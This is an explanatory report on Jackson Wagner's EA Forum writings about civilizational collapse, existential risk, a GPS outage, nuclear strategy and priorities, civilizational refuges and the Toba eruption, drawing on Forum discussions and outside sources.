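# Jackson Wagner on civilizational resilience and existential risk

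## Jackson Wagner's writings and the ideas they assume

Jackson Wagner is an aerospace engineer turned scriptwriter who has posted on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2021. The Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Some of Wagner's writing there deals with events that could wreck or end civilization, how people might prepare to survive them, and why most people give them so little thought. A larger part has nothing to do with disasters.

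Wagner worked from 2020 to 2023 at Xona Space Systems, a company that plans a successor to GPS made of many small satellites in low orbits. An older Forum profile still lists that job and points readers to Wagner's newsletter on EA topics and blog about video games. Wagner now writes scripts for Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that covers subjects such as artificial intelligence and the far future, and reports a special interest in new institutions. Wagner's examples are prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts; charter cities, which would be allowed to write many of their own rules; and georgism, a tradition that favours taxing the value of land.

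### The posts and the comments

Wagner's page on the EA Forum has 19 posts from between June 2021 and April 2025, one of them under Tandena Wagner's name. They range from a script about charter cities to an estimate of the size of heaven, presented as longtermism in 1888. Three deal directly with catastrophe. One of these, "Nuclear Strategy in a Semi-Vulnerable World", appeared in June 2021. Its title plays on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, roughly the idea that some future technology will very likely devastate civilization unless the world changes how it governs itself. The Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* page lists the essay among its readings.

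The other two came out three days apart in October 2021. In "X-Risk, Anthropics, & Peter Thiel's Investment Thesis", Wagner interprets an investor's account of why markets ignore the end of the world. (Anthropic reasoning takes into account that observers exist only in the outcomes they survive.) "The Toba Supervolcanic Eruption" is creative nonfiction about early humans living through an eruption some 75,000 years ago. It took second place in the Forum's Creative Writing Contest.

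When the list had 19 posts, those three essays had received four comments in total, while a short post asking whether EA could make use of a news cycle about Elon Musk and world hunger had received 43. Readers have offered very little criticism of the essays, so most of the testing of their ideas has to come from elsewhere.

In a fourth text in this group, *How bad would it be if GPS satellites were shot down* (2026), Wagner draws on years of work at Xona to work out what would happen if satellite navigation failed. Wagner promises a second part on its military uses and on remedies. This is the only one of the four texts based on Wagner's profession, and it has the most arithmetic.

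Much of the remaining material is in Wagner's comments, which number 381 according to the profile. They range from one about whales and nuclear submarines, which Wagner labels "95% a joke", to thousand-word replies that are in effect short essays, though Wagner wrote them to answer particular people and did not fit them together afterwards. Wagner has no full essay on pandemics, which many people in EA rank near the top of their list of dangers, but uses them as examples and comparisons. Covid-19 is the point of comparison in the GPS essay, and Wagner mentions pandemic preparedness among other causes when somebody asks what EA groups lobby for.

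### Collapse, extinction and existential catastrophe

Wagner's readers on the Forum mostly know a set of terms that outsiders tend to confuse with one another. A single hypothetical war is enough to show how the terms differ.

The EA Forum's *Civilizational collapse* page, which users edit, defines collapse as a drastic fall in population, or in political, economic or social complexity, across essentially the entire world and for an extended period. A nuclear war that killed most people and ruined most industry would meet that definition. Whether it was also an existential catastrophe would depend on what happened to the survivors. If they farmed, saved some books, and had cities and laboratories again after three hundred years, it would not be one, because humanity would have regained its prospects despite billions of deaths. If they went on farming for as long as the Earth stayed habitable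 and never rebuilt, it would be an existential catastrophe without extinction, because humanity would have permanently lost most of what it could have become. If the survivors gradually died out, the war would have led to extinction, which is also an existential catastrophe.

At the end of the Toba essay, Wagner recommends *The Precipice*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord counts unrecoverable collapse as one of three main types of existential catastrophe, along with extinction and a dystopia with no way out. Existential risk is the risk of any of the three.

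The first two versions of the war look exactly the same the day after. They differ in what happens over the following centuries, and people living through the collapse could not tell which version they were in. This is why much of the argument about civilizational collapse depends on the chance of recovery, which is unknown. The EA Forum defines civilizational resilience as humanity's capacity to resist collapse or to recover from it.

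Global catastrophic risk, the broadest of these terms, means a risk of serious harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity can recover. There is no agreed threshold. Bostrom defines the "devastation" of civilization as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. Covid-19 was a global catastrophe by most people's standards, but it fell far short of Bostrom's threshold.

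### Why the far future changes the ranking

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic illustration in 1984, comparing peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing everyone also rules out all the people who might have lived afterwards. Wagner makes the same appeal through feeling. *A Tenuous Thread* ends with an invitation to listen for "faint trillions of voices", the people of a future that present choices could still prevent.

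Someone can reject this on the ethical view that people who never come to exist are not harmed by that, which makes the last one per cent count for about as much as any other. Someone can also accept that the far future matters but doubt that anyone now alive can do much about it. Nuclear war is still important in either case, because the deaths of billions of living people are reason enough to work on it. These doubts change how a disaster that humanity recovers from compares with one that it doesn't.

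An existential risk factor raises existential risk but is unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe directly. The usual example is a great-power war. Most of the world might survive one, but it might also speed up the development of new weapons and stop rivals from cooperating on other problems.

### A disaster that falls short

The GPS essay is a good place to apply these terms because Wagner says at the start that losing GPS "isn't an X-risk" (existential risk) but would be a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 or bigger.

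GPS consists of about thirty American satellites roughly 20,000 kilometres up, each carrying atomic clocks and broadcasting precise time signals. Wagner sees two serious ways to lose the whole system. A superpower at war could shoot the satellites down, sabotage them with its own satellites, or jam them from orbit. Someone could also hack them, which Wagner thinks has become more plausible now that AI models find large numbers of unknown flaws in critical software. Solar storms worry Wagner less, because navigation satellites are heavily shielded against radiation and storms from a star like the Sun seem to reach at most about four times the strength of the Carrington event, the great storm of 1859.

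4G and 5G mobile networks would fail over the first few days as the towers lost their exact timing. Ports and city traffic would jam. The power grid would become harder to monitor and repair but would probably keep running, and farmers would still be able to plant. Wagner reckons that even if the catch of wild sea fish fell to zero, the world would lose about 1 per cent of its food calories. Researchers at ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after global disasters, put the threshold for a real food crisis at 5 per cent.

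Wagner's estimate of the cost of a GPS outage starts from two government studies that differ by a factor of about ten. In the American study, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a 30-day outage costs the United States around $1 billion a day. In the British study, a seven-day outage costs the United Kingdom £1 billion a day, which Wagner scales up to between $7.5 billion and $11 billion a day to match the American economy and population. The estimates differ mostly because the British study included dropped emergency calls and hours lost in traffic, while the American study counted benefits to private business. Wagner settles on $2 billion to $5 billion a day for 2021, then doubles it to between $4 billion and $10 billion for 2026, reasoning that the economy's reliance on GPS has probably doubled again.

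Wagner values the loss from 750,000 early deaths among Americans from Covid-19 at $0.6 trillion, counting eight lost years of healthy life per death at $100,000 a year. Other losses bring the total to about $1.8 trillion for the first year, or $5 billion a day.

The doubling is the weak step in the estimate. Wagner reports that in the British study the benefits of satellite navigation roughly doubled between 2017 and 2021, but the cost of an outage rose by only about 6 per cent, because some sectors had become better at coping. Wagner doubts the 6 per cent figure and may be right. If it is closer to the truth, though, the 2026 estimate stays close to $2 billion to $5 billion a day, and only the top of that range matches Covid. Wagner also guesses, more loosely, that a sudden loss might cost rich countries 15 per cent of their output or more, which is higher than the doubled range of roughly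 5 to 12 per cent of an American economy of about $30 trillion. None of this changes the main conclusion, because every one of these figures is far below Bostrom's threshold and an outage would last several years at most, the time it takes to build and launch replacements.

One commenter argued that nobody would destroy the satellites except in an escalating war between great powers, by which time shipping and much else would already be in a slump as bad as Covid's. Wagner agreed about the war. The objection lowers the estimate, because harm the war has already done can't also be attributed to the loss of GPS. But the war also adds a danger that a daily cost doesn't capture. Wagner points out that difficulty repairing the grid matters much more when an enemy is attacking it.

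Another reader remarked that even Covid could count as an existential risk if it prolongs the "time of perils", the period in which humanity can destroy itself but has not yet made itself safe. In this report's terms, the reader was describing a risk factor. Ord puts existential risk over the coming century at about one in six, or a little under 0.2 per cent a year if spread evenly. On that rough basis, a disaster that delayed safety by two years would add about a third of a percentage point, which is a lot for an event that looks survivable. This assumes that the disaster delays the things that make the world safer without delaying dangerous technologies. If it slows both equally, most of the extra risk disappears. The commenter offered no argument either way.

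### Choosing what to work on

People in EA commonly rank problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability: how big the problem is, how little is being done about it, and how much extra effort would help. A huge problem can still be a poor choice to work on if capable people are already handling it or if nobody knows what to do.

The stakes in protecting GPS are large, but Wagner says outright that it is not a new cause area for EA. In Wagner's judgement, the American military is handling most of the problem, though not all of it, and stock exchanges have bought their own atomic clocks. Civilizational resilience as a whole is a stronger candidate. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has called it a "potential highest priority area", meaning that it might join the top problems if somebody examined it more thoroughly.

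Wagner tends to be lenient about tractability when assessing institutional reforms. When readers of the charter cities script objected that governments would seldom agree to such a project, Wagner added a passage on the failed attempts in Madagascar and Honduras, but also replied that political difficulty is "almost a fully general argument" against reform of any kind. The reply is fair in that an objection that applies to every reform can't be decisive against one of them, but a defender of charter cities still has to show that they are more feasible than other reforms. The same question arises for any plan to change how states handle their weapons.

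### Before, during and after

Work on a catastrophe can aim at three different moments. Prevention stops it from happening. Damage limitation keeps it from growing into something worse once it has begun. Recovery helps the survivors rebuild. For a nuclear war that threatens humanity through collapse, the three correspond to three numbers multiplied together:

chance of existential catastrophe = chance of war × chance that war brings collapse × chance that humanity never recovers

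With invented values of 20, 25 and 10 per cent, the result is 0.5 per cent. Halving any one of these values halves the result, so someone who cared only about the far future would fund whichever halving cost least. Everyone else has a reason to lean towards prevention, because only prevention saves the people the war would kill.

The June 2021 essay covers nuclear strategy, which concerns whether and how states use their weapons and so belongs mainly to prevention and partly to damage limitation. The GPS essay is mostly about damage, and its most useful evidence is the contrast between industries with backups and those without. Airliners carry inertial systems that track position without any outside signal, and the American aviation regulator requires old radio beacons to stay in service, so Wagner expects only a slight rise in accidents, whereas delivery firms would be in trouble on the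 first day.

Wagner discusses recovery most fully outside the long essays. In one comment, Wagner proposes cheap ways to save some species from nuclear war or from mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. The Toba essay is a story of survivors, though its closing pages return to prevention by discussing dangers that humans create. The essay on Thiel fits none of the three categories. It addresses the prior question of why investors, and perhaps everyone else, have so little reason to pay for any of this work.

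## Nuclear war and its place among longtermist priorities

Wagner's June 2021 essay on nuclear strategy is an alternate history of the world after 1950 in which atomic bombs are much easier to make than in reality. The idea came from another Forum user, who had asked how often nuclear weapons would have gone off if every government had owned some since the early Cold War. Wagner claims no special knowledge of nuclear policy and writes as a "typical internet layperson". The essay received no comments.

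It starts from a thought experiment in Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. As an example, Bostrom imagined that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not confiscate all the glass and metal, or keep the method secret for long, because other physicists would work it out. Even in his optimistic version, people destroy many cities and the survivors live under constant surveillance.

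The hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball, a technology that will very probably devastate civilization unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing forbidden things, states have no reliable way to solve coordination problems among themselves, and motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He puts most of his hope in much stronger policing and global governance. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such technologies are extremely unlikely to appear, and treats the two as ends of a continuum. Wagner's "semi-vulnerable"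 world is somewhere in the middle.

### A bomb made from ordinary uranium

In Wagner's version, a bomb still needs uranium, but natural uranium packed in TNT is enough. (In reality, this would not cause a nuclear explosion.) Real bombs need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, and the world limits the spread of nuclear weapons mainly by controlling these materials. Without that barrier, anyone with a few kilograms of uranium could have a bomb.

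Wagner thinks civilization could survive this because uranium, unlike glass, was not already in every house in 1950. Governments would seize the mines and permanently ban atomic power. But uranium deposits are scattered over several continents, so any nation determined to have the bomb would get it, though lone individuals usually would not.

The next obstacle is delivery. No country had intercontinental missiles in 1950 and few had long-range bombers, so a poor country's best hope would be to smuggle a warhead into an enemy port. Wagner expects control of missiles and aircraft to become a second barrier, which would give the world some time to adjust. But this period would be unstable. Nuclear strategists widely believe that the real Cold War became more stable in the mid-1960s, once each superpower could be fairly sure of hitting back after a surprise attack, largely because submarines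 are hard to find. Many countries in Wagner's world would have no submarines and would feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. Anonymous attacks would also become more tempting because there would be so many suspects.

Bostrom treats these as different vulnerabilities. One arises when small groups can too easily cause mass destruction, the other when powerful actors gain by striking first. Wagner's world has the first vulnerability mildly and the second severely. Bostrom doubts that "moderately easy nukes", where five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small bomb, would be enough to devastate civilization, so Wagner's optimism about survival is close to Bostrom's view.

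### Policing by empires

Wagner expects fewer wars between states in this world, but some would be nuclear, and in perhaps half of civil wars someone would set off a stray bomb in a city. The world could tolerate this or try to suppress it. Wagner lays out six possible outcomes, from most to least centralized: a single world government, a close alliance of the major powers, rival empires, superpower proxy wars, regional standoffs, and a fragmented world with widespread bombings.

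Wagner's most likely scenario is a world of rival empires, which may also be the best one available. Britain and France keep their African colonies with American support, the United States polices Latin America, and the Soviet Union and China do the same in their own spheres. Wagner admits that this would be repressive and fragile. It also depends on the Soviet Union and China cooperating. If they armed rebels instead, the West would have to either attack the two countries first or retreat behind its own borders.

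This scheme partly undermines itself, because Wagner expects independence movements and revolutionaries in Africa and Latin America to set off a bomb every few years, and prolonging colonial rule would give more people a reason to join them. Scale is also a problem. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a 2023 guide for donors by the researcher Christian Ruhl, stresses that the harm from a nuclear war grows faster than the size of the war. Its illustrative figures are 100,000 deaths from a terrorist bomb and a billion from an all-out war. On those figures, an imperial order that prevented one terrorist bomb every year for a century would save 10 million lives, and a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of all-out war would cancel that gain. Wagner lists the possibility that a world government would stop small wars while making the biggest ones more likely, but doesn't weigh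 one effect against the other.

Whether distant nuclear wars are worth policing depends on what Wagner calls contagion, the tendency of a small nuclear war to draw in bigger powers. If contagion is weak, the great powers could guard their own ports and stay out. Wagner is unsure how strong it is, but suspects that most bystanders would want to make it very clear that they were not involved. The cause of contagion affects which conflict is the bigger worry. If nuclear weapons themselves spread a war, perhaps because leaders fear losing any missiles they don't fire, it is a clash between India and Pakistan; if rivalry between great powers does, it is a limited fight between the United States and China over Taiwan.

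When Wagner first sketched these ideas, one reader objected that a series of accidents would eventually lead to a general nuclear war. Wagner answered that in 1950 nobody had the missiles for one, and the reader was convinced. That answer applies only to the first few decades, and Wagner concedes in the finished essay that the looser arrangements would drift "off the rails" as each nation's capabilities advanced.

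Wagner then describes the real world as "just doing universal proliferation in slow-motion". Nine states have nuclear weapons some eighty years after the first bomb. At that rate, about one new nuclear state every nine years, the rest of the world would need more than 1,600 years to follow. Wagner allows that in the best case proliferation may be too slow to matter compared with everything else that changes, and that the delay gives time to develop norms, treaties and defensive technology.

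Wagner suggests that if the world drifts towards spheres of influence, it might be useful to help small countries form voluntary unions like the EU, where they would do better than under a distant superpower. Wagner doesn't extend the case for central control to artificial intelligence, where Wagner would rather have more decentralization and experiments in governance. Even incompetent empires can suppress a weapon, but making AI safe is a technical problem that Wagner doubts any existing government could solve.

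### Who already works on it

In August 2023, shortly after the film *Oppenheimer* came out, Rockwell (2023) asked the Forum in *Nuclear safety/security* why EA gave nuclear risk less attention than AI safety or biosecurity. Wagner replied within the hour with some reasons "I just thought up", and said that they did not come from knowing any specialists in the field. They are mostly guesses at other people's thinking, though Wagner's own opinion shows in a few places.

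The initial guess was that the field is already fairly crowded. Foundations, think tanks and university departments have worked on nuclear war since the early Cold War, and the American military employs many people to think about it. But 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* says the community that worked to prevent catastrophe during the Cold War "has all but disappeared". Money had certainly become scarce by 2023. Founders Pledge estimated philanthropic funding at about $30 million a year after the MacArthur Foundation decided to leave the field.

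The replies to Wagner addressed the same point. David Manheim, who knew some of the people in EA who had looked into nuclear risk, broadly agreed with Wagner and added that two funders, Open Philanthropy and Longview, had investigated the subject and kept their work on it small. A Founders Pledge staff member objected that his colleague Ruhl and Longview both saw plenty of good projects without funding. Ruhl gave work on crisis hotlines as an example. Manheim corrected himself, noting that Longview had given the topic significantly more prominence as other funders withdrew.

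David Denkenberger, a co-founder of ALLFED, accepted that the field as a whole is less neglected than AI safety but said that preparing to feed people through a nuclear winter is more neglected. He cited simulations that repeatedly draw uncertain inputs at random, in which such preparation was about as cost-effective as AI safety. He has an interest in the answer, and the simulations are only as reliable as the ranges chosen for their inputs. But his point about neglect doesn't depend on the simulations. A military that spends billions on deterrence may spend almost nothing on emergency food, so one can infer little about the gaps in the nuclear establishment from its size.

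### Whether anyone would survive

Wagner then guessed that committed longtermists rank nuclear war lower because it is less likely to kill everyone, asking, "wouldn't New Zealand still make it?"

The main threat to a country so far from the targets is nuclear winter. If smoke from burning cities carried enough soot into the stratosphere, it could block sunlight for years and lower temperatures and rainfall until most crops failed. Scientists disagree about how much soot the fires would produce and how much would rise that high. Shulman and Thornley cite both alarming and sceptical studies in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter with risk estimates from as late as 2025. They report Luisa Rodriguez's estimate that famine after an American-Russian exchange would kill 5.5 billion people on average. Shulman thinks a severe winter is less likely, and emergency measures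 more likely to work, than that figure implies, but he still expects billions of deaths.

Toby Ord shares Wagner's hunch about New Zealand. He thinks that nobody is likely to target it, that the surrounding sea would spare it the worst of the cold, and that it would probably keep most of its technology and institutions. A May 2020 note on the Forum, *Why I’m less optimistic than Toby Ord about New Zealand*, accepts that the country would probably escape attack and keep producing food. But it questions whether the institutions would survive, since perhaps more than a billion people might try to get in, desperate governments might attack, and world trade might stop. None of these dangers makes it much more likely that every New Zealander would die, so Wagner's narrower point stands, though it leaves open whether the survivors would rebuild, and with what values.

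The figures that Shulman and Thornley take from Ord show that nuclear war's ranking depends on whether one measures existential risk or the risk of mass death. For the next century, Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000, from engineered pandemics at 3 per cent and from AI at 10 per cent, which makes the risk from AI a hundred times that from nuclear war. But he puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5 per cent, and on the chapter's assumptions such a war would kill at least 5 billion people. Someone who mainly wants to prevent deaths on that scale would see AI as only about twice as large a problem. In the Forum thread, Manheim also doubted that most biological risks could be existential, since a disease that killed over 99.9 per cent of people seemed very unlikely to him.

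### The last one per cent

Parfit claims that the last one per cent of deaths matters more than the first 99. Suppose that eight billion people are alive and that, if humanity survives, another trillion (an invented figure) will live later. A war that kills 99 per cent of people kills 7.92 billion. Killing the remaining 80 million would also prevent the trillion future lives, so it would be about 126 times as bad as killing the first 7.92 billion.

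That ratio assumes that the 80 million would recover. If they might not, the first war already puts part of the future at risk, and the gap shrinks quickly. The table shows how many times worse the second step is than the first in expected lives lost, treating a failed recovery as the loss of the whole future.

| Chance that the survivors recover | One trillion future people | One thousand trillion future people |
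|---|---|---|
| Certain | 126 | about 126,000 |
| 99 per cent | 55 | 99 |
| 90 per cent | 8 | 9 |
| 50 per cent | 1 | 1 |

When recovery is uncertain, adding more future people hardly changes the ratio, because both wars threaten them. Nathan Young, who argued in the thread that nuclear war deserves lower priority, thought the long-term future had a 60 to 90 per cent chance of being fine even if only 1,000 to 10,000 people were left. Those odds would make the last step between 1.5 and 9 times as bad as the first. With 80 million survivors, the odds should be better and the ratio higher, but the ratio would be enormous only if recovery were nearly certain. Ruhl similarly objected that Young was treating extinction as the only kind of existential catastrophe.

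The longtermist claim, as Wagner puts it, is that the last step is "a bazillion times worse". Wagner can't accept this "all the way, emotionally", and says nuclear war already "maxes out" Wagner's emotional scale of importance. Wagner doesn't offer this as an argument against longtermism, and grants that other people may be better at trusting the multiplication over their feelings. Wagner adds in passing that they may also be more confident of recovery. Judging from the table, confidence in recovery seems to matter more than the feeling does.

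### What governments should pay anyway

Shulman and Thornley argue that nobody has to settle this to justify far more spending on prevention. They also object that if losing the future is overwhelmingly bad, as longtermists argue, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now for tiny reductions in risk, which no democracy would accept.

Their alternative is the cost-benefit test that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They propose a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion, and assume that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Each of the 330 million Americans would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million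 a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7 per cent a year for ten years, it is $646 billion, still well above the cost. They count no benefit to foreigners or the far future.

The 0.1 points are a judgement, which they defend by saying that the package would surely avert a catastrophe in at least one out of a thousand worlds like ours. The nuclear measures alone would need to achieve much less. They would probably cost no more than $10 billion over the decade, so at the same rates they would pay for themselves by lowering the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points. Ord's 5 per cent a century is roughly 0.5 per cent a decade, so the measures would have to remove only about one part in 330 of the danger. If nuclear winter turned out mild, the world's death toll would fall, but the American toll would fall less because Americans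 would be among the targets.

So the case for government spending on nuclear risk holds without Wagner's longtermist argument. It doesn't settle whether a donor should prefer nuclear work to AI safety, because both can pass the test. It also depends on the measures reducing risk on balance.

It also requires a nuclear war to be reasonably likely, which Manheim partly questioned. He argued that more than seventy years without nuclear use suggest the situation is somewhat stable, and that strong norms against use help keep it stable. But this record is weaker evidence than it looks. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year since 1945, close to the average of the forecasts that Founders Pledge collected, the world would have had about a 46 per cent chance of reaching 2023 without one. The record is therefore strong evidence against a risk of 5 per cent a year, but hardly any evidence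 against a risk of 1 per cent.

They are also mostly years of rivalry between two superpowers. The Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026) describes China as moving rapidly toward parity with the United States while Russia keeps the largest arsenal. Founders Pledge had already warned that deterrence theories built for two rivals may not work for three, though it also lists ways a third power could calm a crisis.

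### Access and the nuclear sponge

Wagner thought the biggest immediate obstacle was a lack of access to decision-makers. People in EA can influence AI safety because, as Wagner put it in 2023, the top AI laboratories are in the San Francisco Bay Area and their researchers go to some of the same parties as people in EA. Biosecurity is in between, since it is partly an academic field that people can influence through papers, conferences and charities. Presidents and armed forces decide nuclear policy, half of them in rival countries, and Wagner knew nobody at the US Strategic Command or in China's missile force.

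Wagner had dismissed political difficulty when readers raised it as an objection to charter cities. The objection carries more weight here, because the argument compares causes and claims that nuclear war is harder to influence than the others. But access can be built. Wagner wonders whether EA would have had more access if the movement had cared about nuclear war from the start. If so, the lack of access is partly a result of the low priority it is meant to explain. Outsiders have also sometimes succeeded without access. One of the reviewers of the Founders Pledge guide cites the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, through which the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union, as a case where donors drew attention to a problem early and government money followed.

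Wagner's last reason, and the hardest to answer, is that even people who have access often can't tell which measures help. The example given is the "nuclear sponge". The United States keeps about 400 long-range missiles in silos, mostly in thinly populated areas. To destroy them before launch, an enemy would have to use at least one warhead on each, so the silos might absorb hundreds of warheads that could otherwise hit cities. If the United States scrapped these missiles on its own, the world would have fewer weapons, but a war might kill more people.

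That would depend on what the enemy did with the spare warheads, and strikes on silos would spread fallout over a wide area. The silos may also make war more likely. Their missiles can't move, so a president who sees signs of an attack is under pressure to fire them before they are destroyed, even though the warning may be false. Ord would take them off that kind of alert. The missiles could therefore make a war less deadly but more likely, and Wagner doesn't claim to know which effect is larger.

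Founders Pledge finds the same uncertainty across the field. A country with a very small arsenal may aim it at cities because it has too few warheads to threaten the enemy's forces, and specialists still disagree about whether a promise never to use nuclear weapons first would be a good idea. This uncertainty doesn't fit well with Manheim's remark that experts robustly agree that little can be done except "on the margin". Even if he is right, donors only ever work on the margin, so his point is a weak reason for them to stay away.

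The guide recommends funding what it calls "right of boom" work, meaning hotlines, ways of controlling escalation and ways of ending a war after the first weapon has gone off. Few donors have supported this work, and the largest wars do most of the harm. The usual objection is that making nuclear war look survivable could make leaders more willing to risk it. Founders Pledge calls that a fair concern and wants more research on it, so donors are left unsure about these measures too. The objection seems weaker for Denkenberger's emergency food, since it is hard to imagine a government starting a nuclear war because the survivors would have enough to eat.

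## Refuges, rebuilding and the preservation of species

Emergency food could keep billions of people alive through a nuclear winter. A refuge would protect a few thousand at most, in the hope that they could rebuild if nearly everyone else died.

In April 2022 a working group of three people was trying to get a civilizational refuge built. *Help us make civilizational refuges happen* (Linch, 2022) lists three purposes for it. Scientists could work there on vaccines and treatments during a biological catastrophe without catching the disease. A "Foundation-style" refuge would hold enough people, knowledge and materials to restart civilization after a collapse. A values refuge would keep certain ideas alive, such as impartial concern for others. The group cared most about the first and third purposes. Funders had shown some interest, but the group had no chief executive, and it had to expand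 its technical requirements from ten pages to about forty before it could discuss a feasibility study with architects.

### Borrowing from space stations

Wagner answered in May by suggesting hiring engineers who build life support for space stations. They already know a lot about cleaning air and recycling water, which a refuge sealed against the outside world has to do for itself. Planners of underground bases on the Moon and Mars face the same problems on a larger scale. Wagner also described a "crazy vision" of a bunker company that pays for itself. It would attract ambitious staff with the prospect of one day digging cities on Mars, and meanwhile sell high-quality bunkers to governments and "eccentric billionaires".

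Another commenter, Dem0sthenes, proposed Mars as the refuge. Linch replied that a Mars colony would cost many times more than a refuge on Earth, would not be much safer, and would be far harder to rebuild from after most catastrophes, since even a ruined Earth is probably more hospitable than Mars. But Linch thought lessons and talent from space colonization might be very useful for refuges on Earth, which is roughly what Wagner had said.

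The overlap seems real, and it partly answers a later criticism of bunkers in general. SimonKS (2024), in *The Bunker Fallacy*, argued that nobody finds out whether a bunker works until the disaster comes. SimonKS would rather put farms, water treatment and power generation under an existing town, where people would use them every day and discover the faults. Life support on the International Space Station is tested daily in this way. But cargo ships bring the station its food and spare parts, and no space station has had to make its own pumps and filters or store decades' worth of them. A refuge that outlasted the factories outside would have to do one or the other.

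The business idea is easier to check, because companies already sell bunkers. The philosopher Nick Beckstead looked at the American market in 2014. One firm was asking $50,000 for a place in shelters that each held 1,000 people and cost between $6 million and $20 million to build. That is $6,000 to $20,000 a place, so the firm would make a large profit if it filled its shelters. Demand has grown since, according to *Sales of nuclear bunkers are soaring right now* (Mendoza, 2024), which also cites experts who consider bunkers basically useless in a nuclear blast.

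This supports Wagner on profit but is less encouraging about the refuge. If customers will pay for a bunker that experts think won't work, the seller has little reason to spend money on decades of air recycling. Someone replying to SimonKS pointed out that militaries and billionaires mostly want to get through a few hours or weeks of danger, after which some kind of normal society returns. A company could get rich serving them without ever learning to build what Linch's group wanted. Governments might ask for more, though Wagner gives no reason to expect it.

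### Who would live there, and what they would know

In March 2022 a Forum user called Lakin suggested that a long-term bunker would most likely fail because of social strife and a bad culture. The only reply described a refuge much bigger and more secure than any military one. It would be airtight and unusually deep, probably with a small nuclear power plant, and would house hundreds or thousands of people along with the tools to restart industry. The commenter thought life among that many people would be fairly normal, since they could avoid each other and mix with different groups, and that even if some residents started killing each other, most would survive unless somebody wrecked the life support.

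The commenter worried more that a thousand people, however well chosen, might lack the skills to keep an industrial civilization going, and might slowly lose it even if everyone in the bunker survived. They could come out and farm, but that would be a precarious position for the last thousand humans.

A library would help less than one might expect. Scientific American's *Doomsday*, a 2008 article about storing human knowledge on the Moon, argues that science, medicine and engineering are partly oral traditions, which depend on skilled people teaching others in person and on a population large enough for specialists. If the first generation was too busy surviving to teach its children to read, the books would be useless to them. Vaniver is more hopeful in *Biodefense Shelters*, and guesses that textbooks sent back to the Romans would have brought industry forward by 1,500 years. Both could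 be right, because the Roman Empire had tens of millions of people to use the textbooks.

### Whether a refuge adds anything

Beckstead doubted that refuges would help much in most disasters. Nuclear wars, asteroids and supervolcanoes would kill mostly through hunger and would probably leave many survivors, so a refuge's food, tools and trained people would be a tiny share of what remained in the world. He could think of only one sudden disaster in which a shelter might plausibly save the species, a pathogen engineered to kill everybody, and even then the residents would have to be inside before it spread. Submarine crews and more than a hundred largely uncontacted peoples already provide some of that isolation. He thought biosecurity and sturdier farms and industry were better uses of the money, although he allowed that a refuge might offer a degree of isolation and coordination that ordinary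 survivors would lack.

About 25 people interested in shelters met near Oxford for a weekend in August 2022 to consider shelters against biological threats. Vaniver, who attended, calls the weekend a "successful failure" because it showed that the option had low value, and most of the effort then stopped. Isolated islands already provide much of the protection that a shelter would. A ship reaches the Pitcairn Islands about once a year, so if the world took six months to notice a terrible pandemic, the islanders would have about an even chance of hearing of it before anyone landed. Nobody enters North Sentinel Island, whose people violently keep outsiders away. A new shelter would therefore be an additional backup, which is worth much less than the first one.

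Living in a shelter is also unpleasant. When Vaniver asked the group who would move into one or put their family in one, nobody raised a hand. Vaniver's favorite idea was an island farm worked by young people doing national service under strict quarantine, which would at least keep the place permanently occupied. Vaniver emailed a lobbyist about it. Soon afterwards, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its charitable fund had been the main prospective buyer, so the collapse removed most of the money from the field.

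Vaniver's argument depends on the disease passing between people and dying out when it has no one left to infect. Mirror bacteria might not do this, and if they could live in soil and water, an island would offer little protection but a sealed building might offer a lot. A December 2024 post listed on the EA Forum page estimates that a shelter against mirror life would cost perhaps $10,000 a person for materials alone. Wagner's life-support engineers would have more to do against mirror bacteria than against any other threat discussed here.

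### The Toba eruption

The people in Wagner's Toba essay, *A Tenuous Thread*, had no refuge. Gertler (2021) announced in *Creative Writing Contest* that the essay had won $3,000 as the highest-scoring nonfiction entry. Because it is nonfiction, its facts deserve checking as well as its prose.

The essay begins with early humans. Wagner writes that between a million and half a million years ago, only about 50,000 were alive at any one time, living in bands of a few dozen in eastern Africa. For thousands of generations they neither died out nor multiplied. Then, about 75,000 years ago, Toba erupted. According to Wagner, the world cooled by about six degrees Celsius within a year, rainfall fell by a quarter, and the haze lasted for five years or more. Wagner depicts a starving wanderer crossing the dried-out savannah, with the cities of the future as a mirage that fades whenever the survivors'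 chances get worse.

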